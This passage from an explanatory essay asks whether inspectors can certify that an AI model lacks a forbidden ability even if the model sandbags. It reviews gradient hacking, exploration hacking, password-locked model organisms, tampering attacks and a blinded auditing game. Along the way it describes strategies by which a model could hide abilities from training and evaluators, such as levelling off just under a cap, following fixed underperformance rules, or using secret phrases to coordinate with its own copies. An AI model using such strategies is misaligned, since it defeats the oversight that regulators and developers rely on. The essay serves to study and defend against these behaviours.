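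To hide an ability, a model would need a similar arrangement, in which every small step toward using the ability made its performance worse. It would have to predict how changes throughout its own computation would affect its output, then reorganise that computation accordingly. Hubinger thought this would be easier in some cases, for example if the model had direct access to its own weights, or a database where it could record commitments about how it would respond to being changed. An inspector can exclude both cases by cutting off the model's access to its weights and to any such database before training starts, including any long-term memory it uses in ordinary work.

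EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises an attempt by members of that research group to build a working example of gradient hacking by hand in a real model. They found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning) argues more indirectly, from research on tamper resistance. Developers of openly released models want safety training to be hard to undo. One method, TAR, directly searches for weights that keep their safety properties under fine-tuning, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently defeat it. These developers control the data, the training algorithm and the weights, whereas a model in training can affect only its own internal activity and outputs. If people with that much control can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability probably can't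 either.

The post claims this only for current models and this narrow kind of training. Tamper-resistance methods may improve. They are also usually applied to a model that has already learned most of what it knows, while a model with its own goals might start to shape itself earlier. The methods' failure so far is evidence that such weights are hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exist.

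Using this argument in a certificate is somewhat circular, since it assumes that the model isn't vastly superhuman in order to show that it is below the cap. But the assumption is much weaker than the conclusion. If supervised fine-tuning stays reliable well into the superhuman range, an inspector needs only rough evidence that the model is below the level where it stops being reliable, and can then use the evaluation to check whether the model is below a much lower cap. A crude bound based on training compute might be enough evidence.

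### Carlsmith's hypothesis about checkable tasks

Supervised fine-tuning is limited to tasks for which someone can supply examples. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, Carlsmith (2023) considered whether training would also work when people can recognise success but can't supply examples. The hypothesis is that if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has, then existing training techniques can get the model to do it, with rare exceptions.

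His example, adapted from the researcher Carl Shulman, is a computer that you don't know how to hack and that will show a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. The model can hack it, but would rather do anything else. You can see whether the banana appears. Under the hypothesis, you could probably train the model to make it appear despite that preference.

Carlsmith also gives a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can perform themselves. When the model fails at one of these tasks, trainers can show it what it should have done. They can't do this for the blue banana, because they don't know what a successful attack looks like.

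The main argument for the hypothesis is that the ability is already in the model, so training only has to bring it out, and a reliable check gives training a target. The main argument against it is that trainers may see only failed attacks, even after telling the model to try different approaches. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis was true and presented it as a subject for research.

The case that capability is easier to verify than values relies partly on the model's uncertainty about what people know. If a model deliberately fails at a task its trainers can perform, supervised fine-tuning could expose it and might also alter the motives it wanted to protect. Since the model may not know which tasks those are, its safest policy could be to perform honestly on nearly everything. Carlsmith points out that the model's uncertainty, rather than the power of training, prevents sandbagging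 in this case. Whether honesty is the model's better bet depends on how confident it is that nobody, including other AI systems, can do the task. A certificate that relied on this would include an assumption about the model's beliefs.

The "rare exceptions" also matter more to an inspector than to someone who wants useful work. If one checkable task in a hundred is an exception, a laboratory can still get good work from the model on the other 99. But an inspector certifying a cap on a model's ability to do AI research has to know that AI research isn't one of the exceptions. Carlsmith acknowledges that a robust system of capability evaluations would have to identify the exceptions in advance.

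Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt suggested a way that a model might hide an ability even when testers can check its outputs. The model might have a secret phrase that it would say to other copies of itself when it judged the time right for a coordinated rebellion. Testers could feed any output to another copy and see whether that copy starts to misbehave, but the model could give the phrase such a low probability that it never comes up in training. Shlegeris didn't know whether any model would have such a phrase. The ability to do frontier research seems harder to hide this way, because there are many routes to a good result and partial successes along each of them.

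The hypothesis also depends on what "can do" means. One commenter noted that researchers often count a model as capable of a task if quick fine-tuning gets it to do the task, which would make the hypothesis true by definition. Another commenter replied by proposing separate standards for the two halves. Under this proposal, a model that can't gradient hack is capable of a task if it would do the task after fine-tuning on a small set of good demonstrations, at most 1,000 or so. The demonstrations can be hypothetical, since people may not know how to perform the task. A model that might gradient hack is capable of a task if it would do the task when that served its goals. People "can get it to do" the task if they could succeed with a large budget for research and computation, perhaps 1% of what the developer spent on pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

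The 1,000 demonstrations are one answer to the question, left open earlier, of how much extra training creates an ability instead of revealing it. The 1% budget is there because an attempt with little training can fail for many uninteresting reasons. But if every ability needed its own attempt, testing a thousand abilities would take ten times the budget of the original pre-training. The 1% budget is therefore manageable for a cap on one named ability but hardly for a cap on a model's general level, unless training a model out of sandbagging on a few tasks also stopped it from sandbagging on the others. The commenter suggested trying this with about ten abilities chosen at random, in the hope that the model would learn to do its best on every task.

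### A one-in-a-million chance of success

Whether reinforcement learning can bring out a hidden ability depends largely on how often the model succeeds before that training. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance and testers make 100,000 independent attempts, they have only about a 9.5% chance of seeing any success, by the same arithmetic used for the 300 failures. They would need about 3 million attempts to raise that to 95%.

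Running 3 million attempts might be feasible for a short programming exercise. If each attempt is a research project that occupies a machine for a day, 3 million attempts would take more than 8,000 machine-years.

The effect on training is easy to see in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that many developers use for language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO converts each attempt's reward *R* to (*R* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. This value determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. If one attempt in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt gets a value of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces whatever the model did in the successful attempt. If all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns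 nothing from the rewards. (A small constant added to *σ* avoids division by zero in this case.)

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define exploration hacking by two conditions. The model must be extremely unlikely to produce the attempts that trainers hope for on a significant part of the training tasks, and it must be able to produce them. That ability would show up either in its response to a similar prompt or in the behaviour of a model with slightly different weights. The definition distinguishes exploration hacking from gradient hacking because the model controls the data that it learns from but doesn't manipulate the learning process.

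An inspector who sees a flat reward curve can observe only the first condition, and a model that lacks the ability would produce the same curve. To distinguish a model that is resisting training from one that lacks the ability, the inspector has to find the similar prompt or the nearby weights. If the inspector doesn't find them, some of the original doubt remains. The problem is not only theoretical, because Jang and colleagues have trained models that resist reinforcement learning in this way.

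*A conceptual framework for exploration hacking* describes a model that allows some improvement as long as its performance stays below the level that would raise safety concerns. A cap makes that level public, so the model could let its score climb and then level off just under the limit. The result would look like a successful elicitation that had reached the model's real ceiling.

But keeping the chance of success so low is difficult. A model that slips once in 1,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times in 100,000, and training would reinforce each success. According to Jang and colleagues, a model can avoid this only if it knows that it is in training, tends to reason about the consequences, finds a workable strategy, follows it, and keeps following it while training pushes the other way. Some strategies make this easier. A rule such as always choosing the shortest answer doesn't require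 the model to know the right answer, whereas choosing a wrong answer on purpose usually means working out the right one, which the model may then give by mistake.

Trainers can also make slips more likely. Redwood Research, which studies how to use possibly misaligned AI systems safely, lists several ways to do this in *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*. Trainers can first have the model imitate good human work, so that it starts from at least that level. If a complete example is too hard to write, they can correct individual steps in the model's own attempts. They can also train several different models together and reinforce in all of them the best attempt any of them makes. To hide an ability, the models would then have to agree on exactly what to avoid and never break the agreement by accident.

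How much each slip weakens the model's habit of holding back depends on how far the correction spreads. If training on one good attempt also makes the model hold back less on other tasks, it will produce more good attempts, and training on those will weaken the habit further. Such a cascade could in principle draw out abilities that no person could have demonstrated. Redwood Research considers this possible but uncertain, and describes its early experiments as some evidence against a rapid cascade.

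### When training fails for ordinary reasons

Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* treats gradient hacking as the main threat to supervised fine-tuning. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives more weight to ordinary failures. It requires a developer to show three things before claiming that training has removed sandbagging. First, a model that would hold back on the test tasks would also hold back on some of the training tasks. Second, holding back there would lower its reward or raise its error. Third, training would then remove the behaviour thoroughly enough that it also disappears from the test.

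Small samples can undermine the claim that training covered the behaviour. Suppose testers randomly split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with another copy of itself, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set. Training would then never have acted against the behaviour, and the model's low score on that task would be little evidence that it lacks the ability. If it holds back on two tasks, the chance that both are in the test set is still about 22%. Using thousands of tasks would avoid this problem, but nobody has thousands of independent frontier research projects to use as tests.

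Developers sometimes deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, because training the model on the exact skill being tested may teach it that skill instead of showing whether it already had it. Less overlap reduces that risk, but the model may then do its best on the training tasks and hold back only on the test.

Demonstrations can also differ from the test in who wrote the text, and a model may be able to recognise its own writing. It could then imitate human demonstrations well during training but still fail when it has to write a long answer alone. Trainers might prevent this by inserting human passages at irregular points in the model's own work, so that it can't predict who will write the next part.

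The people who supply the demonstrations or judge the results determine whether holding back lowers the model's reward. They have some advantage, since a person can spend a week evaluating or improving something the model produced in five minutes. That may not be enough if the model is much better than people or works differently. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to imitate the humans might do worse than one that kept its own approach, and the evaluation would then understate the model's ability even if it wasn't sandbagging.

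A reader made a related point to Hubinger about the video game Qbert, in which an AI system once found a bug that gave it an enormous score. A model trained on games played by human experts would probably not find the bug, but reinforcement learning might. Hubinger agreed and said that playing well by human methods and finding some way to get a high score are different abilities. Supervised fine-tuning on human research gives a good estimate of whether a model can do research roughly as people do. But a cap on AI research has to cover any method that works, so inspectors would also need reinforcement learning to look for other methods.

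Training may not stop a model from holding back, even when holding back raises its error. Human demonstrations are expensive, and a small number may not be enough. If the model holds back on only a handful of many training tasks, the effect on its average error may be too small for training to correct. A more worrying possibility is a model that learns as it works and carries what it has learned forward in an internal state. Training on tasks that last days might give it a general ability to learn that also works over a month, even though no one trained it on tasks that long. If developers can't train on month-long tasks, they can't use training to bring that ability out. Redwood Research raises this concern about architectures in which much of the computation passes through such a state.

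Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) divide the way reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour into five stages. Some training tasks must provoke the behaviour, the model must sometimes act differently, the difference must change the reward, the change in reward must alter the model, and the alteration must carry over to other tasks. If any stage fails, the behaviour can survive, so a model can be bad at sandbagging and still go on doing it. For example, random grading errors may hide the benefit of an honest attempt, and a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point also helps to preserve any unwanted behaviour it began with.

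Training on frontier AI research would run into many of these problems at once. Inspectors can check the final result by measuring whether the new model beats the best existing one. But each check comes at the end of a long and costly project, and a single score gives little information about which decisions were good. In practice, inspectors would train on parts of the work, such as fixing an experiment or choosing the next one, and argue that a model that has stopped holding back on the parts will not hold back on the whole. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* is "highly uncertain" about how difficult it is to prevent sandbagging, and expects training to stop it easily in some areas but sees little hope in others.

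*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds a practical obstacle to supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning models often develop their own ways of reasoning, which training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. A drop in performance after such training would be hard to interpret. Inspectors can reduce these difficulties with money and expertise, and they can practice on models that researchers have deliberately trained to underperform.

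### Skills that nobody can demonstrate

Critics can reply that capability is no easier to verify than values when the skill is superhuman, which is where verification matters most. Nobody can write worked examples of a skill that no person has, so testers can't use supervised fine-tuning. They have to use reinforcement learning and assume that the model isn't exploration hacking. The model may also know that people can't do the task, in which case the risk of being caught would not deter it from underperforming.

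Hubinger thought inspectors could reduce this problem by training the model on the best examples they have, then using reinforcement learning to push it further. If the model can't tell where human skill ends, it can't tell which tasks it can safely fail. He also described a case where it could tell easily, in which testers train a model to look for signs of deception inside itself, using examples from other models. If the model is deceptive and the testers haven't noticed, it can infer that they don't know how to find this kind of deception, so it can safely fail.

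The strength of this objection to an avoidance plan depends on where the plan sets the cap. The forbidden ability in the regulator's example is frontier AI research, which human teams do every day. Inspectors can therefore collect real research decisions, ask experts to improve the model's attempts, and compare its work with that of a good team. A cap at or below human level mostly needs Carlsmith's weaker hypothesis, which covers tasks that people can perform. A plan that allowed systems far beyond human experts in some areas, and capped them at a still higher level, would need the stronger one. The defenders' reply is therefore much more convincing for a low cap.

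The demonstrations are a weak point even for a low cap. People find it very hard to write out a long chain of reasoning in the form a reasoning model would use, and a project lasting months yields only one example. It is not yet known whether such examples would be good enough to force a model to show its ability.

The test itself is also risky. To show that a model can't do frontier research, inspectors would try hard to train it to do frontier research. If they succeed, the model fails certification and they have a copy that can do what the cap forbids. Another of Hubinger's readers worried that fine-tuning a powerful model on a dangerous task might be unsafe before anyone had evaluated its alignment. Hubinger answered that it is safe given a strong reason to rule out gradient hacking, or exploration hacking with reinforcement learning. Those conditions concern whether the training works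 as intended, but the inspectors would still have to keep the trained copy secure and delete it afterwards.

### Best effort as a narrow form of alignment

A critic could accept all of this and still say that getting full performance from a model disposed to underperform is an alignment problem, which it is by Carlsmith's definitions.

However, it matters how much the inspectors have to change the model. In the blue banana example, the model is assumed to have a strong preference against the task. If training works, it does the task anyway, and its other preferences may be unchanged. The inspectors have changed its behavior only on a task they chose, where they could see the result, and only for the length of the test. They don't need to understand its preferences or know how it will behave when nobody can check. Even if the training makes its values worse, the capability certificate still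 holds, because the inspectors can discard the altered copy.

The inspectors still have to argue that the training worked, which brings back some of the harder alignment questions. They must show that the model didn't exploration hack or gradient hack. Both claims are partly about what the model is capable of, and testing them with ordinary evaluations leads to a regress. Redwood Research notes that a model that could gradient hack might also hide that ability from a test for it.

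For gradient hacking, inspectors can stop the regress with evidence from outside the model. Even people with full control of the training have repeatedly failed to make models resist fine-tuning, and this evidence doesn't depend on the inspected model's cooperation. The regress is harder to stop for exploration hacking, because a model can fail consistently just by following a fixed rule. Inspectors would have to make the model's slips frequent enough for training to catch, find signs of the hidden ability in its internal workings, or show that it lacks either the awareness to follow such a rule or the motive, which would be a claim about its values.

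## Experiments with models trained to hide abilities

An inspector who trains an ordinary model and sees no improvement can't tell whether the training failed or the model never had the ability. Researchers get around this by building models whose hidden abilities they know. They train a model to do badly on some task except under a secret condition, and try to recover the ability without using that condition. Because they can switch the ability back on, they can measure how much of it an inspection method has missed. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

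### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used a password as the secret condition. Their models used their full abilities when the prompt contained the password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. The team then tried to unlock the models by training them further, without the password, on programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

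On tasks that required long answers, one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because its single-letter answers give a model much less to learn from than worked solutions do. On finding faults in code, a large performance gap remained no matter how many demonstrations the team used.

Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password. But training on a subject the team had never locked did little to unlock the locked subjects. An inspector therefore can't assume that training a model on tasks it already does honestly will reveal an ability it hides.

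Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a small model that often makes mistakes, worked less well. The locked models trained on them ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. The team pointed out that this result weakens the conclusions from some real evaluations, such as those in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

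Greenblatt's team also trained the models with rewards for correct answers, without demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and fault-finding, where the locked models still sometimes succeeded. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked models imitated a model so weak that they rarely produced a correct answer to reward. A model that had learned to produce random text when locked didn't recover at all.

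*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several ways of drawing out abilities that models had been trained to hide. According to a summary by Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning the models generally worked better than putting worked examples in the prompt.

### Tampering as a stress test

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much inspectors miss if they can only write prompts. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Saving versions at several stages gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that searched for effective prompts and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

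The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, and guessing would score about 25%. The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 26% while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an inspector limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

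Within 16 steps, fine-tuning on no more than 128 examples undid every unlearning method that kept the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, mostly withstood these short attacks, though it fails under longer fine-tuning and its models could barely write fluent text. A developer who wanted to bring a model under a cap by unlearning the forbidden skill would have to choose between a reversible change and a damaged model.

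Che and colleagues propose tampering with models to get conservative estimates of their abilities, meaning estimates that err towards overstating them. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The researchers then tried private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models.

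This is useful evidence for a certificate because it suggests that a short fine-tuning run usually recovers at least as much ability as prompts nobody has thought of yet would. But prompts recovered more than fine-tuning on five models, and longer training might recover more than either. The 65 models are also less varied than 65 unrelated models would be, because they all descend from one small model and most are successive stages of the same eight procedures. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered many such attacks into a common toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat the comparison on other models.

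### Five models and a blinded team

In these studies, the researchers knew that the model had a hidden ability to recover. Inspectors usually don't know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes an attempt to reproduce that uncertainty.

A red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model on some tests unless a secret condition held. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had no hidden abilities. The red team also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to cause false alarms.

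A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. Cedar sandbagged on many of them, while Oak did so only on the hacking exercises. The blue team could compare each model with a small one it knew to be honest, but could not compare the five models with one another.

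For the first 160 person-hours, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. For the next 80, it could also train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average.

| Model | What it was doing | Confidence that it was sandbagging, before training | Confidence after training |
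|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hiding nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hiding nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Hiding nothing | 95% | 95% |

The rules probably made these figures more extreme than the team's real opinions, because the team could win only by giving sandbaggers at least 90% and honest models at most 50%. Even so, the first report was badly wrong to name Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed".

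Reading transcripts didn't help with Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. It also regularly produced false alarms. One automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible sign that it was aiming for a middling score to avoid attention.

Yew was the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so they took its ordinary mistakes as signs that it was holding back. Inspectors who use a model's size or training budget to judge what it should be able to do could make the same error.

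Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, had nothing to do with the tests. Honest models often gained as much from prompting as the sandbaggers did, and Cedar gained less than Yew. The team's one correct verdict in the first phase, on Oak, rested partly on an 8-point gain from prompting, but the same reasoning also led the team to accuse all three honest models.

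Probes did better, giving clearly raised deception scores for Cedar on many tests, and for no other model so consistently. However, Baobab's quirks also raised the scores, and the probes on Oak didn't respond to its sandbagging. The team discovered this when it told Oak to sandbag and the scores didn't rise, so it disregarded those probes. It gave the remaining probes little weight because it was never confident that they were detecting deception rather than something else. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work by Natarajan and colleagues, which found that probes vary from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception.

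After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, hoping it would disrupt the sandbagging before it damaged the underlying ability. The best score under noise averaged 1.09 times the starting score where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times where it wasn't. The difference was too small and irregular to identify a sandbagger. Noise had roughly doubled the scores of models prompted to sandbag, so a method that works on one kind of model organism may fail on another.

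### What one demonstration did

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single transcript in which a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, solved a task from the test. Cedar improved sharply, especially on the tests where it had been holding back most. As a result, the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tests, saw no improvement at hacking, and became less confident in its verdict, which had been correct. When the researchers trained Oak on the hacking exercises after the game, one demonstration raised its hacking score by about 35 points. So in both sandbagging models, a single correct demonstration restored full performance, as long as it came from a test on which the model was holding back.

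Models that hid nothing also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team remained convinced that it was sandbagging, and the small honest model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always replied the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

Even Oak's 35-point gain was a poor measure of how much ability it had been hiding. Its hacking score rose by only 13 points when the red team unlocked it, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as practice with the format of the exercises. The blue team's method may also have inflated the gains slightly, because it kept whichever stage of training scored highest.

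### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

To detect sandbagging, inspectors have to determine why a score went up. A 10-point gain could mean that the model had been holding back or that it had misunderstood how to present its answers. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers who ran the game, acknowledge that password-locking has the same structure as innocent under-elicitation, because in both cases the model does better under some condition that the tester hasn't found. *Propensities Please* (2026) adds that testers may not know the model's real capability, which they would need to know to measure a shortfall.

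Removing sandbagging succeeds if the model ends up performing as well as it can, whatever was keeping its score down. The blue team doesn't need to know why the score rose. One demonstration could therefore restore both sandbaggers' performance while leaving the blue team unsure which models had been sandbagging.

A capability certificate depends on the model's score after training. Suppose the cap is 60% on a collection of research tasks, and training raises a model from 30% to 45%. The inspector can record 45% without deciding whether the model had been hiding the difference. If training raised it to 65%, the model would fail, as it should even if it had been honest. For this purpose, the false positives that spoiled the blue team's verdicts are mostly better measurements. Where a model has only copied the demonstration, as in tic-tac-toe, the new score overstates its ability, but the only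 risk from that error is that the inspector wrongly refuses a permit.

This makes the inspectors' task easier than the blue team's in one respect but harder in another. The researchers could unlock Cedar and Oak afterwards and see that nothing was missing, but with a real model, a score that stops at 45% might be the model's limit or might be as far as the training could take it. Detection is still useful as a check on removal. If a well-tested probe kept indicating deception after the training, an inspector would have a reason to withhold the certificate.

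The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, gives another reason to keep trying to detect sandbagging: a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. This matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, but less to someone who only has to establish that it is below a cap, unless the other deception affects the evidence.

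A more serious limitation is that the demonstration must come from the right test. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41, but training Oak on other tests barely changed its hacking score. This agrees with what Greenblatt's team found about subjects it had never locked. It also counts against the idea of training a model on about ten randomly chosen abilities so that it learns to do its best at everything. A model that hid only its ability to do frontier AI research would already do its best on those ten, so the training would have nothing to correct.

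The blue team also trained the models to be generally helpful and stop refusing requests, but neither sandbagger improved. The same technique had recovered hidden performance in *The Elicitation Game* and other studies. The researchers suggest that those studies may have succeeded because their training material was closer to the tests.

Inspectors would therefore need demonstrations of frontier research itself, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* says may be infeasible to produce. They would also need permission to train the model, which the AI Security Institute notes external testers don't always have. A regulator could make that permission a condition of certification. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) treats it as settled that supervised fine-tuning already brings out hidden capability when testers have access to the weights. That is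 a fair summary of the results for the model organisms studied so far, as long as someone can supply the demonstrations.

### How much a flag or a clearance is worth

Suppose a regulator screens models with a detector, 5% of models hide a forbidden ability, and the detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. These figures are invented, because five models are far too few to estimate how often the blue team's methods succeed.

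Out of 1,000 models, 50 hide the ability and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 honest models. Only 40 of the 230 flagged models, or about 17%, hide the ability, as do 10 of the 770 it clears, or about 1.3%.

A flag is thus weak grounds for accusing a developer. It could be a reasonable trigger for elicitation training, where a false alarm wastes some effort. A second detector with the same accuracy would raise the 17% to about 46% for models flagged by both, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. In the auditing game, Baobab looked suspicious both to transcript readers and in the probe results.

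The 1.3% matters more for a certificate. It is a clear improvement on 5% and could count as a guarantee in Aguirre's sense, but whether it is low enough depends on what one hidden ability could do. If a single system capable of frontier research can undo the plan, 10 such systems among 770 permitted models is a bad result.

The number is also less certain than it looks, because nobody knows what share of real models hide an ability, and researchers can measure a detector's hit rate only on models they have trained to hide something. If the detector caught only 40% of real sandbaggers instead of 80%, it would miss 30 of the 50, and about 3.8% of the cleared models would be hiding the ability, so the detector would have achieved little.

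False-alarm rates measured on one model don't carry over well to another. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked models 11 yes-or-no questions about whether they had sandbagged. Two ordinary models confessed falsely, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 3 questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6. Three other ordinary models made no false confessions. An inspector who had tested the questions only on those three would have concluded that they don't cause false alarms.

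### Models that resist reinforcement learning

If nobody can write demonstrations of frontier research, inspectors will have to train models by rewarding good results instead. That kind of training mostly brought out the hidden abilities of the password-locked models. Jang and colleagues tried to build models that would resist it by training Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, to follow consistent strategies for underperforming.

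They succeeded on several tasks. In one programming experiment, the model normally passed about 65% of the test cases, but only about 20% when it judged the task to be a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the lower score in a version lightly trained to hide its ability, but barely changed the score of a more heavily trained one. On biology questions, the model became less accurate in apparent evaluations even though training rewarded accuracy, while it kept improving outside them.

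A model that was told to underperform, but not trained to, stopped doing so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a third task, while a model trained to underperform continued for more than 500. So an instruction isn't enough to make the behavior last through further training, and a developer who wanted to cheat would have to do more work. The experiment doesn't address whether the behavior could become as persistent without anyone intending it.

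Supervised fine-tuning undid the resistance. On the biology questions, ten steps of training on correct examples raised accuracy in the apparent evaluations from 80% to 98%. On the programming problems, the lightly trained version took about 80 steps to return to the level it showed when it wasn't holding back, and the other version took about 100.

The programming examples came from a model less than a third of the size, and the researchers filtered out its poor answers. Llama 7B's examples, which were not filtered for mistakes, gave disappointing results. This suggests that the correctness of an example may matter more than the capability of the model that wrote it, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks. If it holds, inspectors could ask trusted weaker systems for many attempts at a piece of research and train on the few that experts judge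 to be good. That would still fail for any step that no trusted system or person ever gets right.

Jang and colleagues' models were also fairly easy to spot. Another AI system, shown only their final answers, could distinguish them from smaller models that really couldn't do the tasks. Adding noise to the weights temporarily improved their scores, but only on tasks that looked like evaluations. Both results are better than the blue team's, but these models reasoned explicitly about underperforming, and the researchers expect others could build stealthier ones.

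### Trained stand-ins and real sandbaggers

All these experiments use models that someone trained or told to hide an ability, but certifying a cap requires dealing with models that might choose to hide one. The experiments could therefore make detection look harder, and removal look easier, than they would be with those models.

Cedar and Oak didn't have to work out when or how to hold back, because the red team had built the policy into them. A real sandbagger, at least among current models, would probably have to reason about this, and inspectors might find that reasoning in its transcripts. Taylor and Bloom suspect that their sandbaggers had little conception of themselves as underperforming, which may have given the blue team less to find with probes and direct questions. In an earlier practice game, the blue team did catch a model that the red team had taught to follow instructions to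 underperform. That model sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

The ease of removal is a bigger worry for a certificate. A short course of fine-tuning made Cedar sandbag, so it isn't very surprising that a shorter one made it stop. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models that they locked from the start of training instead of at the end. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still few. A hidden ability might also be harder to bring out if the model, unlike theirs, had never practised using it openly.

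Training can succeed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a real sandbagger. In experiments described in *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, the system prompt told models to sandbag, and some techniques stopped them by weakening their tendency to follow that prompt rather than by making them averse to sandbagging. The researchers would have preferred to use models that had learned to sandbag in training, but they struggled to make any that resisted even weak techniques.

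A model with its own aims might also respond to the inspectors by doing well on whatever it recognised as training, to avoid being corrected, while still sandbagging where nobody could check its answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists this among the threats its experiments didn't cover. Its tests all had clear right answers, which excludes most of what a frontier researcher does.

Jang and colleagues also looked for this kind of sandbagging in frontier models that they hadn't trained to resist. When these models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their own exploration. They did so more often when they had picked up the information from their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it. They mainly lacked the tendency to act on such a plan, rather than the ability to devise one.

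A more realistic stand-in would sandbag reliably without being directly trained to. *Propensities Please* takes a step in that direction with a model trained on invented documents about a test after which high-scoring models lose some of their abilities. This gives the model a reason to score low. If a model sandbagged for such a reason and a single demonstration still restored its performance, inspectors would have much better grounds for relying on training than Cedar and Oak provide.

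## Inspecting the model's internals

Any ability a model hides is somewhere in its weights, so an inspector who could read them wouldn't need the model to try its best, or to reveal the ability by accident often enough for training to reinforce it. But the certificate would then depend on interpretability, one of the problems that critics say avoidance plans still have to solve.

### What a clean inspection would have to show

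Inspectors with full access can copy every weight and record the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model runs. But it is hard to work out what these billions of unlabelled numbers do.

Inspectors can fail a model just by finding a mechanism for the forbidden ability, but to pass it they have to show that no part of the network, or combination of parts, could produce that ability on any input within the permitted use. Those inputs include long documents, tool results and the model's own notes. If owners may fine-tune the model, inspectors also have to show this for the slightly different weights that fine-tuning would produce.

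Even if researchers understood 95% of what a model computes, far more than anyone can claim today, an inspector would still have to determine whether the other 5% could be enough for frontier research. Having the model report truthfully on itself would be much less work, and alignment researchers have studied a version of that idea since 2021.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of devices its owners don't know how to use. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

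Some actions produce good footage by keeping the diamond safe, and others by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. People watching the footage can't tell the difference, but the predictor must represent it in some form, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the real room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

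An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. People train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it keeps answering truthfully in cases they can't follow.

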